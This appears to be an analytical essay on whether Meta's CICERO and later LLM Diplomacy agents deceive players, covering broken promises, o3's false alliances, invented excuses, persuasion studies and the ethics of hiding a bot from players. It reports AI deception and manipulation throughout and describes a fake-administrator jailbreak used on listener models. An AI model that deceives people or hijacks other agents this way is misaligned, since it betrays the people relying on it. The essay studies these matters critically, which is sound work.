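Park and colleagues treat this answer as CICERO explaining its deception. If the answer was true, however, CICERO attacked pre-emptively because it had come to expect betrayal, which is a reason to change its plans. CICERO's planner predicted Russia's orders, so a log of those predictions could show whether it had expected an attack.

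The explanation may also have had nothing to do with the planner. An intent contains orders but not the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues found that their dialogue model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. The model may have written the kind of excuse people give after a stab. In that case CICERO gave Russia a false account of its motives, much as it invented a girlfriend in another game to explain an absence. But a false excuse after an attack doesn't show that the earlier agreement was false when CICERO made it.

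### Promises from a plan that keeps changing

Even if a log showed that CICERO was planning to support England when it said it would, one could object that such a plan is too unstable to count as an intention.

CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Over 16 turns, that is about 18 per turn, or one every 16 seconds when turns last five minutes. Almost any message could lead CICERO to change its plan. When a person promises support, the listener assumes the intention will last until orders are due, not just until the next message. A person who knew their plans could change this easily and promised support without saying so would be misleading people, even if each promise matched their plan at the time.

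The risk adds up quickly. Say that each new plan has a 2% chance of dropping a promised support, independently of the others. After 18 new plans, the chance that the support survives is

$$0.98^{18} \approx 0.70$$

In this hypothetical case, every promise would be true when CICERO sent it, but three in ten would still fail. CICERO's plans probably changed less often in practice. In the later games, it broke fewer commitments per message than people did, though the counts were rough.

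CICERO drops a promise when another plan offers a high enough score, and the other player's trust can raise that score. For example, England is easiest to attack when it believes France's promise and leaves itself open. A low average rate of broken promises would therefore not fully answer the objection, because CICERO can be more likely to break a promise the more the other player relies on it.

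Park and colleagues' own standard for promises has the opposite problem. They say that an honest commitment must be honest when made and then upheld. If Austria promises Italy support but then needs the army to save Budapest, it fails the second condition, even if it immediately tells Italy about the change. Most people would say that Austria had withdrawn its promise, perhaps sensibly, but not that it had been dishonest. Counting every withdrawn promise as dishonest removes the distinction between a player who lies and one whose circumstances have changed.

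It also matters whether a player who changes their mind warns the other player. Austria, for example, can still write, "Sorry, I need Serbia for Budapest", and give Italy time to defend Greece. CICERO had no rule for sending such corrections, and its value filter tended to discard them. Even if CICERO's promise to England was sincere, its design gave it little reason to warn England once the plan had changed.

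### The verdict under each definition

The same three cases come out differently depending on the standard:

| Standard | England | Demilitarised zone | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, in the traditional sense | Only if CICERO was already planning not to give the support | Not shown | Not shown |
| Intentional deception, as Ward and colleagues define it | Only if CICERO also chose the promise for its effect on England | Not shown | Not shown |
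| Systematically causing false beliefs, as Park and colleagues define deception | Yes, if the pattern counts as systematic | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Park and colleagues' two-part test of an honest commitment | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Lewis's claim that messages match current plans | Depends on the logged plan | No violation shown | No violation shown |

If "systematic" means frequent, a handful of cases among more than 5,000 messages is weak evidence of systematic deception. But the 2023 version of *AI Deception* suggests another reading, in which the false beliefs are systematically related to an outcome that the system's training or functioning promotes. The charge of systematic deception is much stronger on this reading, because CICERO breaks its promises when its planner predicts a gain from doing so.

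Premeditation is possible in the England case, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. The 2023 version goes too far when it calls CICERO "an expert liar" that planned in advance to build a fake alliance. CICERO could not plan a sequence of messages to win England's trust and then exploit it. At most, it could make a single promise that contradicted its current orders and send the wording most useful to itself.

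Even if CICERO's promise to support England was sincere at first, most people would say that CICERO deceived England later. By the time it told Germany that England believed the promise, CICERO was probably no longer planning to keep it. It then attacked without correcting England's belief. This charge is weaker than premeditated deception, but it doesn't depend on the missing log.

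## Agents in which one language model both plans and talks

CICERO's language model could write like a Diplomacy player but could not choose good moves, so its designers gave it a separate planner. Some later agents have no separate planner. A general-purpose language model, like those behind chatbots, reads a written description of the board, negotiates with the other players and then writes its own orders.

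Using one language model to both plan and talk removes the intents and the correspondence filter that tied CICERO's messages to its moves. If a general model playing Austria promises to support Italy into Bulgaria, nothing in the program compares that promise with the orders it submits. Only the model's training and instructions can make it keep the promise.

When one language model both plans and talks, researchers get a written record of the agent's reasoning. CICERO's planner worked with probabilities, but a general model can explain in English what it plans to do and why. Anyone with the logs can compare that explanation with what the agent told the other players.

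### An early version in a gentler game

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this kind for a variant of the game with no winner. Each winter, a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of units, so a player with six centres and two units earns four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years. All seven players can do well by disarming together, but a player with no units can't defend its centres.

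The agent's prompt contained the rules, the board, recent orders and the conversations so far. In a single reply, the model wrote private reasoning, the orders it currently intended to give, and then its messages. The listeners were copies of the same model.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 mostly disarmed, and did better as a group than players who moved at random. But programs that Mukobi and colleagues wrote to exploit them did so easily. With a similar prompt and the standard rules, the models took centres from one another more often, so their aggression depended at least partly on what the game rewarded.

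### The board as text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* describes a harness, a program meant to let any off-the-shelf model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The harness turns the board into text. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighbouring provinces and who controls them, an Austrian fleet in Trieste, and the shortest path to the nearest foreign units and unclaimed centres. The model also receives past orders, its own goals, recent entries from its private diary, and its rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

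All the models send their messages at the same time. Between rounds of talk, each one writes a summary for later use. In the prompt, it is told to include the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them", and is warned that it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders. The model then writes out its reasoning about the moves, followed by its orders.

The team tested each model as France in 20 games that ran until 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of talk per turn. The listeners were six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. France scored a point for each year it survived and a point for each centre it held at the end. If it won, it also scored a point for each year remaining. Counting years from 1900, as the published scores imply, a France that survived to 1925 with ten centres would score 35. These are some of the averages:

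| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick (Meta) | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small (Mistral AI) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Survival alone is worth 25 points, so Gemma's score means it typically finished with about four centres, one more than France has at the start. The larger models did much better, but their margins of error overlap. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may play better.

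The team also ran o3 and Kimi-K2 through the same test without talk, and o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With talk, its lead was only 0.65 points. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. Kimi-K2 could just as well have gained more from talking than o3 did. The difference between the two leads could also be chance, since it is smaller than the standard error implied by the published p-values.

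Talk between models can also change their play in ways that have little to do with persuasion. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play simple two-player games repeatedly. A model switched its action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with non-binding messages.

### Broken promises and clumsy orders

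To measure how reliable the models were, the team used GPT-4o as a judge. One copy picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types. Another then compared each promise with the orders that followed. Over eight games per model, the average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. It varied widely by type:

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
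|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* interprets this pattern as strategic, with models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom, but much of it could come from mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order. The harness makes that order harder to write because its list of possible orders omits supports for other powers' units and it instructs the model to work them out. The judge also counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that sincerely promised Italy support into Bulgaria but forgot the order, or got it wrong, would be counted as having betrayed Italy.

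The neutrality column is therefore better evidence of betrayal, since breaking a promise of neutrality usually takes a deliberate move. Kimi-K2 broke three in ten of these promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash one in ten. Little of the overall gap between the two models arises because Kimi-K2 made more promises of the kinds that models often break. If it had made each type of promise in the same proportions as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48% of its promises overall, compared with about 51% in the actual games.

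The judge may be unreliable. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All three were the same model, so they could also have made the same mistakes.

These figures also cannot be compared directly with CICERO's. CICERO broke a commitment in under 1% of its messages to people, but that is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. In addition, GPT-4o was instructed to count phrases like "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements.

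### Winning over a hostile bloc

The same team tested persuasion by replaying one turn of a game, spring 1920, in which every other power considered the speaker an enemy. The speaker is Turkey in the main text but France in the appendix's prompt. The team prompted the speaker, which still had four centres, to improve the others' opinion of it by one prescribed method: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness or a *jailbreak*, a text meant to make a model abandon its normal instructions. The jailbreak was a fake administrator's command to obey and to reply, "Yes, my liege."

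Three models took turns as the speaker, with 20 trials for each method. All the listeners were copies of Mistral-Small. An attempt succeeded if a listener raised its rating of the speaker from "enemy" by at least one step.

The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time and lying 11%. Lies and apologies did much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, whose confidence intervals included zero in the AAAI 2026 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*. GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing without the jailbreak, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best.

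None of this measures persuasion of people. A person might accept an apology or fall for a lie, but would be unlikely to change sides because a message claimed to come from an administrator. The jailbreak worked because the listener was a program that takes instructions as text. The experiment also measured only what listeners wrote about the speaker, and a listener could upgrade the speaker from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and still attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a player as persuaded only if the player changes their orders.

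In full games, models persuaded opponents to weaken their own positions. In one game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and then tried to take Ankara as well. In 1905, o3 asked Turkey to disband its last fleet and promised an honourable exit and no trouble in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted and also shared intelligence about Italy.

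### The exhibition games

Most accounts of scheming by these agents come from a public exhibition. In June 2025 the media company Every began streaming games between language models on Twitch. Alex Duffy, who built the system and later co-wrote *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wanted to see whether models would lie and betray one another. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, 18 models took part, seven at a time, and each could send the other models up to five messages per negotiation phase.

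Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* (2025) describes dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours. OpenAI's o3 reportedly kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before it attacked. In one game it organised a coalition to stop Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won. DeepSeek's R1 opened a game with the threat, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Anthropic's Claude models tended to keep the peace even when it meant losing. According to the makers' launch notice on Product Hunt, Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone".

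These stories suggest that a general model can carry a deceptive plan from one turn to the next, which CICERO couldn't do because its planner started afresh each turn. A model with a diary can reread what it decided earlier.

But Every chose the most entertaining moments from many games, and its account doesn't include how often each model lied. The line-ups also varied, so a model's results depended partly on its opponents. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, which relays Duffy's article, reports that o3 was the main winner across 15 runs. Fifteen runs are too few to separate skill at lying from skill at moving armies.

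### What human negotiators do differently

Li and colleagues compared models with people more systematically, using the same eight tactics that they had linked to gains in human games. They group the tactics under Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion). The correlations come from 4,000 human games:

| Mode | Tactic | Correlation with centres gained |
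|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Discussing moves | 0.24 |
| Ethos | Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Logos | Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Pathos | Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Pathos | Apologising | 0.18 |
| Pathos | Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Pathos | Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Pathos | Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

Players who used more of one tactic also wrote more, so the group ran a further analysis that controlled for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassurance and sharing information were associated with smaller ones.

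Eventual winners used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly when both had five or six. This makes it less likely that winners used more tactics only because they were ahead.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, reply to the last message in each. No player received these replies, because the games had ended long before. All three models shared fewer personal thoughts and gave less reassurance than people do. They also sounded more certain and seldom teased, hedged or revisited old agreements.

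The researchers then trained the models further on messages from turns in which the sender had gained centres. The models' style became more like that of people, but nobody tested whether they won more often. They may not have, because one thing the models had lacked was reassurance, which was associated with smaller gains among human players after controlling for length.

### Current models with human listeners

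The best recent evidence on how well language models persuade people comes from outside Diplomacy. In four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each group of human persuaders moved people's views less than the models did:

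| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 online workers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't close the gap.

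Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

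In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, against 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. When the researchers surveyed people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A Diplomacy player needs a listener to stay convinced only until orders are due, so the fading matters less. The models' method of persuasion may be harder to transfer. A player with six conversations and five minutes per turn has no time to read 300-word messages. When Austria promises to support Italy, the Italian player wants to know what Austria will order, and facts cannot establish that. The Italian player also knows that Austria may gain by lying, and will see within minutes whether Austria lied.

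Even when limited to human length and speed, the AI did as well as debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In the 2024 games, CICERO's suggestions changed people's orders about half as often as suggestions from other people. The two tasks are too different to compare these results directly, but CICERO's weakness as a persuader is probably a poor guide to how well a current model could persuade people in its place.

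### What a written plan to betray can prove

The dispute over CICERO's promise to England centered on a missing record of what CICERO was planning when it made the promise. An agent that writes down its plans may leave such a record, but the record's usefulness depends on when the agent wrote it.

Suppose a general model is playing France. After the first round of talk it writes in its diary, "Attack England in Belgium. Tell England we will support the move so that its fleet leaves the North Sea." In the second round it promises England the support, and at the end of the turn it attacks. The plan came before the promise and contradicted it, and the diary records what France expected to gain if England believed the promise. This sequence would be much stronger evidence of premeditated deception than anything in CICERO's transcripts. If the model wrote the same entry only after England had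 accepted, France might have changed its mind after making the promise.

The agents in *Welfare Diplomacy* listed their intended orders before writing their messages, because the orders came first in their output and language models write from beginning to end. If an agent listed an attack and then promised support to the target, the attack would be hard to explain as a later change of plan.

The diary entries that the makers and the press have quoted are weaker evidence than this. In the main example from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in the fall of 1906 that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pull back two armies, and offered peace in return. Italy complied. France invaded in the spring of 1908, when Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that a move from Tuscany to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings". The entry shows that the attack was deliberate, but it comes from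 three turns after the offer of peace. Kimi-K2 could have been sincere when it made the offer.

The best-known diary entry from Every's games is a better example. According to Firstpost, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". Here too, o3 was describing a deception that had already happened. The entry resembles CICERO's message that England "thinks" France is supporting it, but CICERO was writing to an ally and had a reason to present the situation in a certain way, whereas no other player could read o3's diary.

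A more basic doubt is whether the written reasoning is related to the model's behaviour. A log of CICERO's intents would have recorded something that shaped its messages, whereas a diary is more text from the same model. The diary becomes part of the prompt for later decisions and can influence them, but the model might have attacked England whatever the diary contained.

Researchers could test this, because the harness can replay a single turn 30 to 120 times for about an eightieth of the cost of full games. They could delete the diary's line about attacking England, leave everything else unchanged and count how often the model still broke its promise. If it attacked just as often, the diary was probably commentary. If it rarely attacked, the written plan was helping to cause the attacks.

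A diary with no mention of deception would be weak evidence of whether the model was honest, because a model can make a false promise without writing down that it is false. CICERO, by contrast, had an intent behind every message about its orders.

### What the prompt put there

*Democratizing Diplomacy* describes its benchmark prompts as minimal, to avoid biasing the models, but the standard prompt for each power sets the goal of "world domination" and tells the model to "Expand aggressively". The instructions for writing orders add that fewer than 18 centres is not enough. A prompt that asks a model whether it intends to keep its agreements also suggests that it might not.

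Prompt wording can greatly change how a model plays. Three rounds of increasingly aggressive prompts cut the share of Mistral-Small's units that held their ground from 58.9% to 24.1%. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The researchers didn't report how the new wording affected promises, but a model told that holding never wins has less reason to leave a neighbour alone.

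In the persuasion study, some of the speakers lied because the prompt told them to, so the 11% success rate measures how well they lied to Mistral-Small and is not evidence of how often they would choose to lie.

In the example of France and England, the agent still deceived England with premeditation if it planned an attack and promised support to make the attack work, regardless of who gave it the goal. The prompt matters when judging whether the underlying model is deceptive by nature. Diplomacy's rules allow lying, so a model that lies after being given those rules and told to conquer Europe may only be playing the game, as a human player would.

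Differences between models are better evidence of their own tendencies, because all of them received the same prompt. Kimi-K2, for example, broke its promises of neutrality nearly three times as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash. But these tendencies may not carry over to other settings. Claude's reputation for peacefulness comes from Every's games. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a researcher who ran simulated nuclear crises between models says that a Claude model built trust by matching its actions to its signals while the stakes were low. Once the conflict grew more serious, it consistently went further than it had said it would.

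## What the human players had agreed to

One defence of CICERO is that the rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so everyone who plays has agreed to it, and even a premeditated betrayal harms nobody.

### The argument from consent

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone who joins a game of Diplomacy knows that the other players may lie.
2. They join freely and can leave.
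3. Someone who knowingly and freely accepts a risk has not been wronged when it comes about.
4. CICERO's opponents had accepted the kinds of deception it practised.
5. Therefore CICERO's deception wronged nobody.

A player who loses a province to a broken promise is worse off, at least in the game. Consent can show only that the player has no grounds for complaint, so the conclusion is limited to whether the player was wronged.

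Albert Carr (1968) made a well-known version of this argument in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks less of a player for bluffing, and argued that private morality does not govern moves that the rules of the game allow. He borrowed the British statesman Henry Taylor's idea that a falsehood is no longer a falsehood when everyone understands that nobody expects the truth.

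Taylor's idea doesn't fit Diplomacy very well. If players never expected the truth, they would ignore each other's messages and lying would be pointless. In the games where people labelled their own messages, they marked only about one in twenty as a lie. Players mostly expect the truth but permit exceptions, so their permission has to be what excuses the lies.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok accepts that deception can be innocent among people who know the rules and are free to leave, as in a poker game or haggling at a bazaar. But many people whom a business deceives don't know they are in a game, or can't afford to quit. Bok holds that a liar can't assume the other person has consented.

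Promises about orders in Diplomacy meet Bok's conditions better than most business dealings, because the rulebook warns players about lies and players can leave the game. The fourth premise is the weak point, because a person can agree to some kinds of deception without agreeing to all of them.

### Lies about orders and lies about life

webDiplomacy's *Rulebook*, as it stood in 2025, says that "Lying is fine in Diplomacy" and then sets limits. Players may not falsely accuse an opponent of cheating, or blame a made-up software bug for an order they gave on purpose, even in a message to one other player. The stated reason is practical, since moderators would waste time investigating. Players also may not make deals based on anything outside the game.

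Other groups set different limits. The *Site Rules* of Backstabbr, another Diplomacy site, prohibit impersonating another player or person. *Diplomacy Rulesets*, a set of house rules for in-person play, notes that some people would enjoy a game that involved picking locks and installing keyloggers but many would not, so it stresses that everyone should have the same sort of game in mind.

If Austria promises Italy support and attacks instead, it has told a lie that both players knew was possible, and Italy could have protected itself by asking what Austria stood to gain. Austria's player might instead invent a death in the family so that Italy's player will feel sorry for them and hold off an attack. webDiplomacy's rules don't mention such a lie, but that doesn't mean players have accepted it. Italy's player can't check the story against the board, and their sympathy is for the person playing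 Austria.

### Not knowing that it was a machine

A player could accept both kinds of lie and still assume that a person was telling them. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, webDiplomacy notified users that it took part in AI research and that certain game modes let people play against AI agents. Nobody told CICERO's opponents that their game included an agent. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a commentary on the study, describes the site's terms of service as warning players that they might face an automated agent, which is a stronger warning than the one Bakhtin and colleagues describe.

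The reference to certain game modes may even have reassured people that other modes had no bots. When the site introduced AI opponents in September 2019, zultar's *AI bots on webDiplomacy* presented them as players for no-press games, in which players can't talk to each other. The lead developer then explained that users could start a game against bots, or tick a box to let bots fill the empty seats in an unranked no-press game. Anyone who remembered this had little reason to expect a bot in a league where players talked to each other.

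Bakhtin and colleagues say they didn't tell the players about CICERO because they wanted to see how well it could pass as human and expected people who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

This makes the secrecy understandable, but it also weakens the argument from consent. The researchers withheld CICERO's identity because knowing it would have changed how players behaved. Its identity therefore mattered to the players, and their agreement to play did not cover it.

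Secrecy may also have helped CICERO win. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary on its games, argues that a hidden program can keep pursuing its own interests after a betrayal without other players learning that it won't take revenge. If they knew, they would have less to fear from betraying it. The people who later played CICERO knowing it was an AI lied to it more often than to each other.

CICERO's disguise involved more than not telling players it was an AI. It played in a small tournament under the name Franz, according to *Meta AI announces Cicero*, although players in the league couldn't see usernames during a game. Its designers also trained it to imitate the timing of human players' messages, partly because they worried that an unnatural rhythm would give it away.

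CICERO passed as human throughout the league. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that its mistakes raised little suspicion because turns were short and people occasionally make similar mistakes. They expected formats with longer negotiations to be harder for it. The league result therefore applies to hurried players who weren't looking for a machine. People who later were looking for one were much better at spotting it.

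### What the players learned afterwards

After the experiments, the team told all the participants about CICERO, asked permission to publish their conversations, and offered ways to contact the researchers directly. Players could refuse publication, but by then they had already taken part in the experiments.

Asking for permission also affected the evidence about CICERO's honesty. One game file that Park and colleagues cite, in which CICERO played France, includes only its conversations with England, Germany and Russia. The other three players may have refused permission. The published transcripts would make CICERO look more honest than it was if players who felt cheated were less willing than others to share their games, and less honest if they were more willing.

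CICERO was also trained on old messages from people who never played against it. Meta licensed the messages from webDiplomacy, which first removed identifying details automatically. In 100 games that people had also redacted by hand, the automatic process removed everything it should have. Meta restricted access to the messages and did not release them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that players might not want their personal conversations revealed, but the privacy safeguards they describe do not include asking those players for permission.

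### The girlfriend on the phone

CICERO was playing France in one game when its infrastructure failed for ten minutes. A human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, a member of the team, posted the exchange on Twitter with a "lol".

Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie. They suggest it may have helped CICERO by making it seem like a human with a girlfriend, and so increasing the other player's trust.

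The wording almost certainly came from imitating people, who often explain in online games why they were away. CICERO's plans contained only orders for units, so they could not mention an outage or a girlfriend. The team already knew that the dialogue model invented details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. These topics were common in the training data, and the program had no information about them when it played.

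To reduce such inventions, the team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". With these blocked, CICERO could not have sent a nearly true excuse like "my internet went down", but it could still send a false one about a girlfriend.

Strategy could still have influenced which reply CICERO sent, because its value filter could have discarded an excuse that made an attack on France look more likely. But the team had set that filter to act only occasionally, and no record of the other drafts has been published. Researchers could test this by recreating the conversation and generating replies with the filter on and off. If the girlfriend excuse appeared equally often in both sets, the filter probably didn't influence the reply.

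Whether CICERO was only imitating human excuses or its value filter had favoured this one matters little to the player who received the message. Either way, that player had reason to believe that France was a person with a private life. CICERO's designers need to know the cause because it determines the remedy. They could correct imitation by removing such excuses from the training data or by giving the program information about the outage. But if the value filter had favoured the excuse, blocking the word "girlfriend" would just lead the filter to pick the next most useful one.

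The reply was probably within webDiplomacy's rules, since it didn't blame a bug or accuse anyone of cheating. A human player might have told the same lie to explain a short absence. But when CICERO told it, the lie also hid from the other player that they were taking part in an experiment. Accepting lies about people's private lives doesn't mean agreeing to have an experiment hidden from you.

### Telling players first

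The strongest reason to tell players beforehand is that they could then choose whether to play. A league game took up to two hours and counted towards a ranking, and some people may have joined to compete with other people. *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers*, a 2025 study of artificial training partners, warns that someone who discovers that a teammate or challenger is an AI may feel tricked or unfairly treated. Three of the four groups in that study raised concerns about deception. Exercise is a different setting, but a Diplomacy player who spent an evening building an alliance with CICERO could easily feel the same.

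If the team had identified CICERO at the start of each game, they could not have tested whether it passed as human. The other six players could also have ganged up on CICERO, and its score would then have measured their attitude to machines as much as its skill at Diplomacy.

CICERO still won most of the later games in which people knew they would face a computer. But each of those games included several copies of CICERO, so the human players could not turn on a single outsider. How well one openly identified CICERO would do against six people is still unknown.

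The researchers could have asked members of the league beforehand whether they would accept games in which one unnamed player might be a program. People who objected could have played elsewhere. Some of those who agreed would have tried to identify the bot, making the test less natural. To measure that effect, the team could have included games with no program and checked whether players were more suspicious and attacked one another more than usual. This would have met Bok's conditions without revealing which player was CICERO.

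Park and colleagues suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a collaborative game instead. The program would then have gained less by deceiving anyone about its plans, but disclosure would still have been an issue, because a person can be just as mistaken about whether a teammate is human.

### What the law requires

Park and colleagues also call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to disclose chatbots in customer service and the chatbots to introduce themselves as AI. Some such laws already exist, including a 2018 California law that Bakhtin and colleagues cite among the safeguards against manipulative uses of technology like theirs. It prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, neither of which a promise of support in a Diplomacy game does.

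Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers don't have to give it when the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and there is an exception for some systems that the law authorises for use against crime. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

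Article 50 makes no exception for games in which players may lie. A company that offered a talking Diplomacy bot to the European public would therefore have to tell players it was a bot, unless they had chosen a mode that was obviously for playing against bots. However, the Act does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Meta described CICERO as purely a research project, so a repeat of its 2022 experiment would probably fall outside the Act. Other laws, the website's rules and the researchers' own ethical standards would then determine whether players learned about the program before or after the game.

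## Whether a narrow game keeps an agent's effects narrow

Players who know that a machine is playing Austria can still believe its messages and act on them, so the program isn't necessarily harmless just because it only plays a board game.

### The argument from narrowness

For a chess program, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The program's objective concerns only the board.
2. Its knowledge covers only the game.
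3. Its outputs affect only the board.
4. Therefore it can't do any harm outside the game.

The third premise is enough on its own. If a program can only move pieces, the worst it can do to its opponent is win, whatever its objective or knowledge. The first two are not enough without it, because a machine can have effects outside its goals and knowledge. A robot lawnmower has no goal except short grass and no knowledge of animals, but it can still run over a hedgehog.

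People who call a program narrow may also have different properties in mind:

| Property | What it limits | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain narrowness | What the program pursues and knows about | A broader goal or wider training data |
| Action-space confinement | What its outputs can affect | A new kind of output, such as messages |
| Low capability | How well it can bring about an effect | A better model inside the same program |
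| Lack of agency | Whether it picks outputs for their effects | A step that compares outputs by their results |

A program can be limited in its domain, action space, capability or agency without being limited in all four. A chess program has a narrow domain and a confined action space, but it can play better than any human and chooses every move for its effect. A general language model that could only submit orders in a no-press game would know about medicine and law, but its outputs would affect only the board. A program that sends the same advertisement to a million people has little capability and no agency, but it doesn't limit what those people do in response.

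Only confinement limits what effects a program can have, while the other properties make harm less likely. A program with a narrow domain has no reason to cause harm outside it and little knowledge of how to do so. A program without agency doesn't try to cause harm, and one with low capability would probably fail if it tried.

### The premises and CICERO

The first premise is true of CICERO's planner, which maximises its expected share of the score. But Bakhtin and colleagues trained the dialogue model to imitate the messages players had sent each other, whether or not those messages were about the board.

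The planner represents other people only as sources of orders. The value filter compares drafts by how each would change the recipient's predicted orders. The team describes this as imposing a causal structure in which "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". CICERO has no estimate of whether the person playing Italy is upset or will want to play again next week, so it can neither plan to upset anyone nor take care to avoid it. If two drafts lead to the same predicted orders, the filter gives them the same value, even if one would badly upset the player.

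The second premise is false of the language model, which was trained on internet text before any Diplomacy messages. Those messages also contained much that had nothing to do with the game, some of it abusive. The team found that the model seldom wrote anything offensive in a peaceful conversation, but that hostile messages could easily elicit offensive replies.

The researchers noticed that CICERO had also learned to overuse "he" for other players, and warned that it might misgender people. Of the common pronouns they searched for in the training messages, 75% were masculine and 1% were feminine. The harm is small, but it shows how CICERO could affect someone outside the game without aiming to and without any way of noticing.

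The third premise fails because CICERO's messages are an open channel, whose effects depend on what the reader believes and does. The person playing Italy might respond by moving an army out of Greece, but they might also tell the rest of the league that Austria's player is a liar, or still be angry that night.

### Why CICERO had no reason to look beyond the board

A defender of CICERO could accept all this and still point out that nothing in the program rewarded an effect outside the game. The dialogue model learned to imitate people, not to get results from them. The planner and the value filter accounted only for the orders players would give. If CICERO had talked Italy's player into giving away their savings, its score would have stayed the same.

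Bakhtin and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation. They cite an earlier warning that a conversational program may learn to nudge people towards some objective, and answer that any manipulation through CICERO's intents is "limited to plans in a board game". This is accurate, since the intents contain only orders, but CICERO could also write about things the intents don't control. They add that people could use this technology to teach someone a skill or to defraud them, and they wanted more research on safeguards before anyone deployed it in the real world.

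Meta told the press in 2024 that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. Fudzilla, a technology news site, had likewise reported when CICERO came out that CICERO could only be used for that game. This describes the program's purpose fairly, but it leaves out the internet text used in training, which Meta (2022) had mentioned when it announced CICERO.

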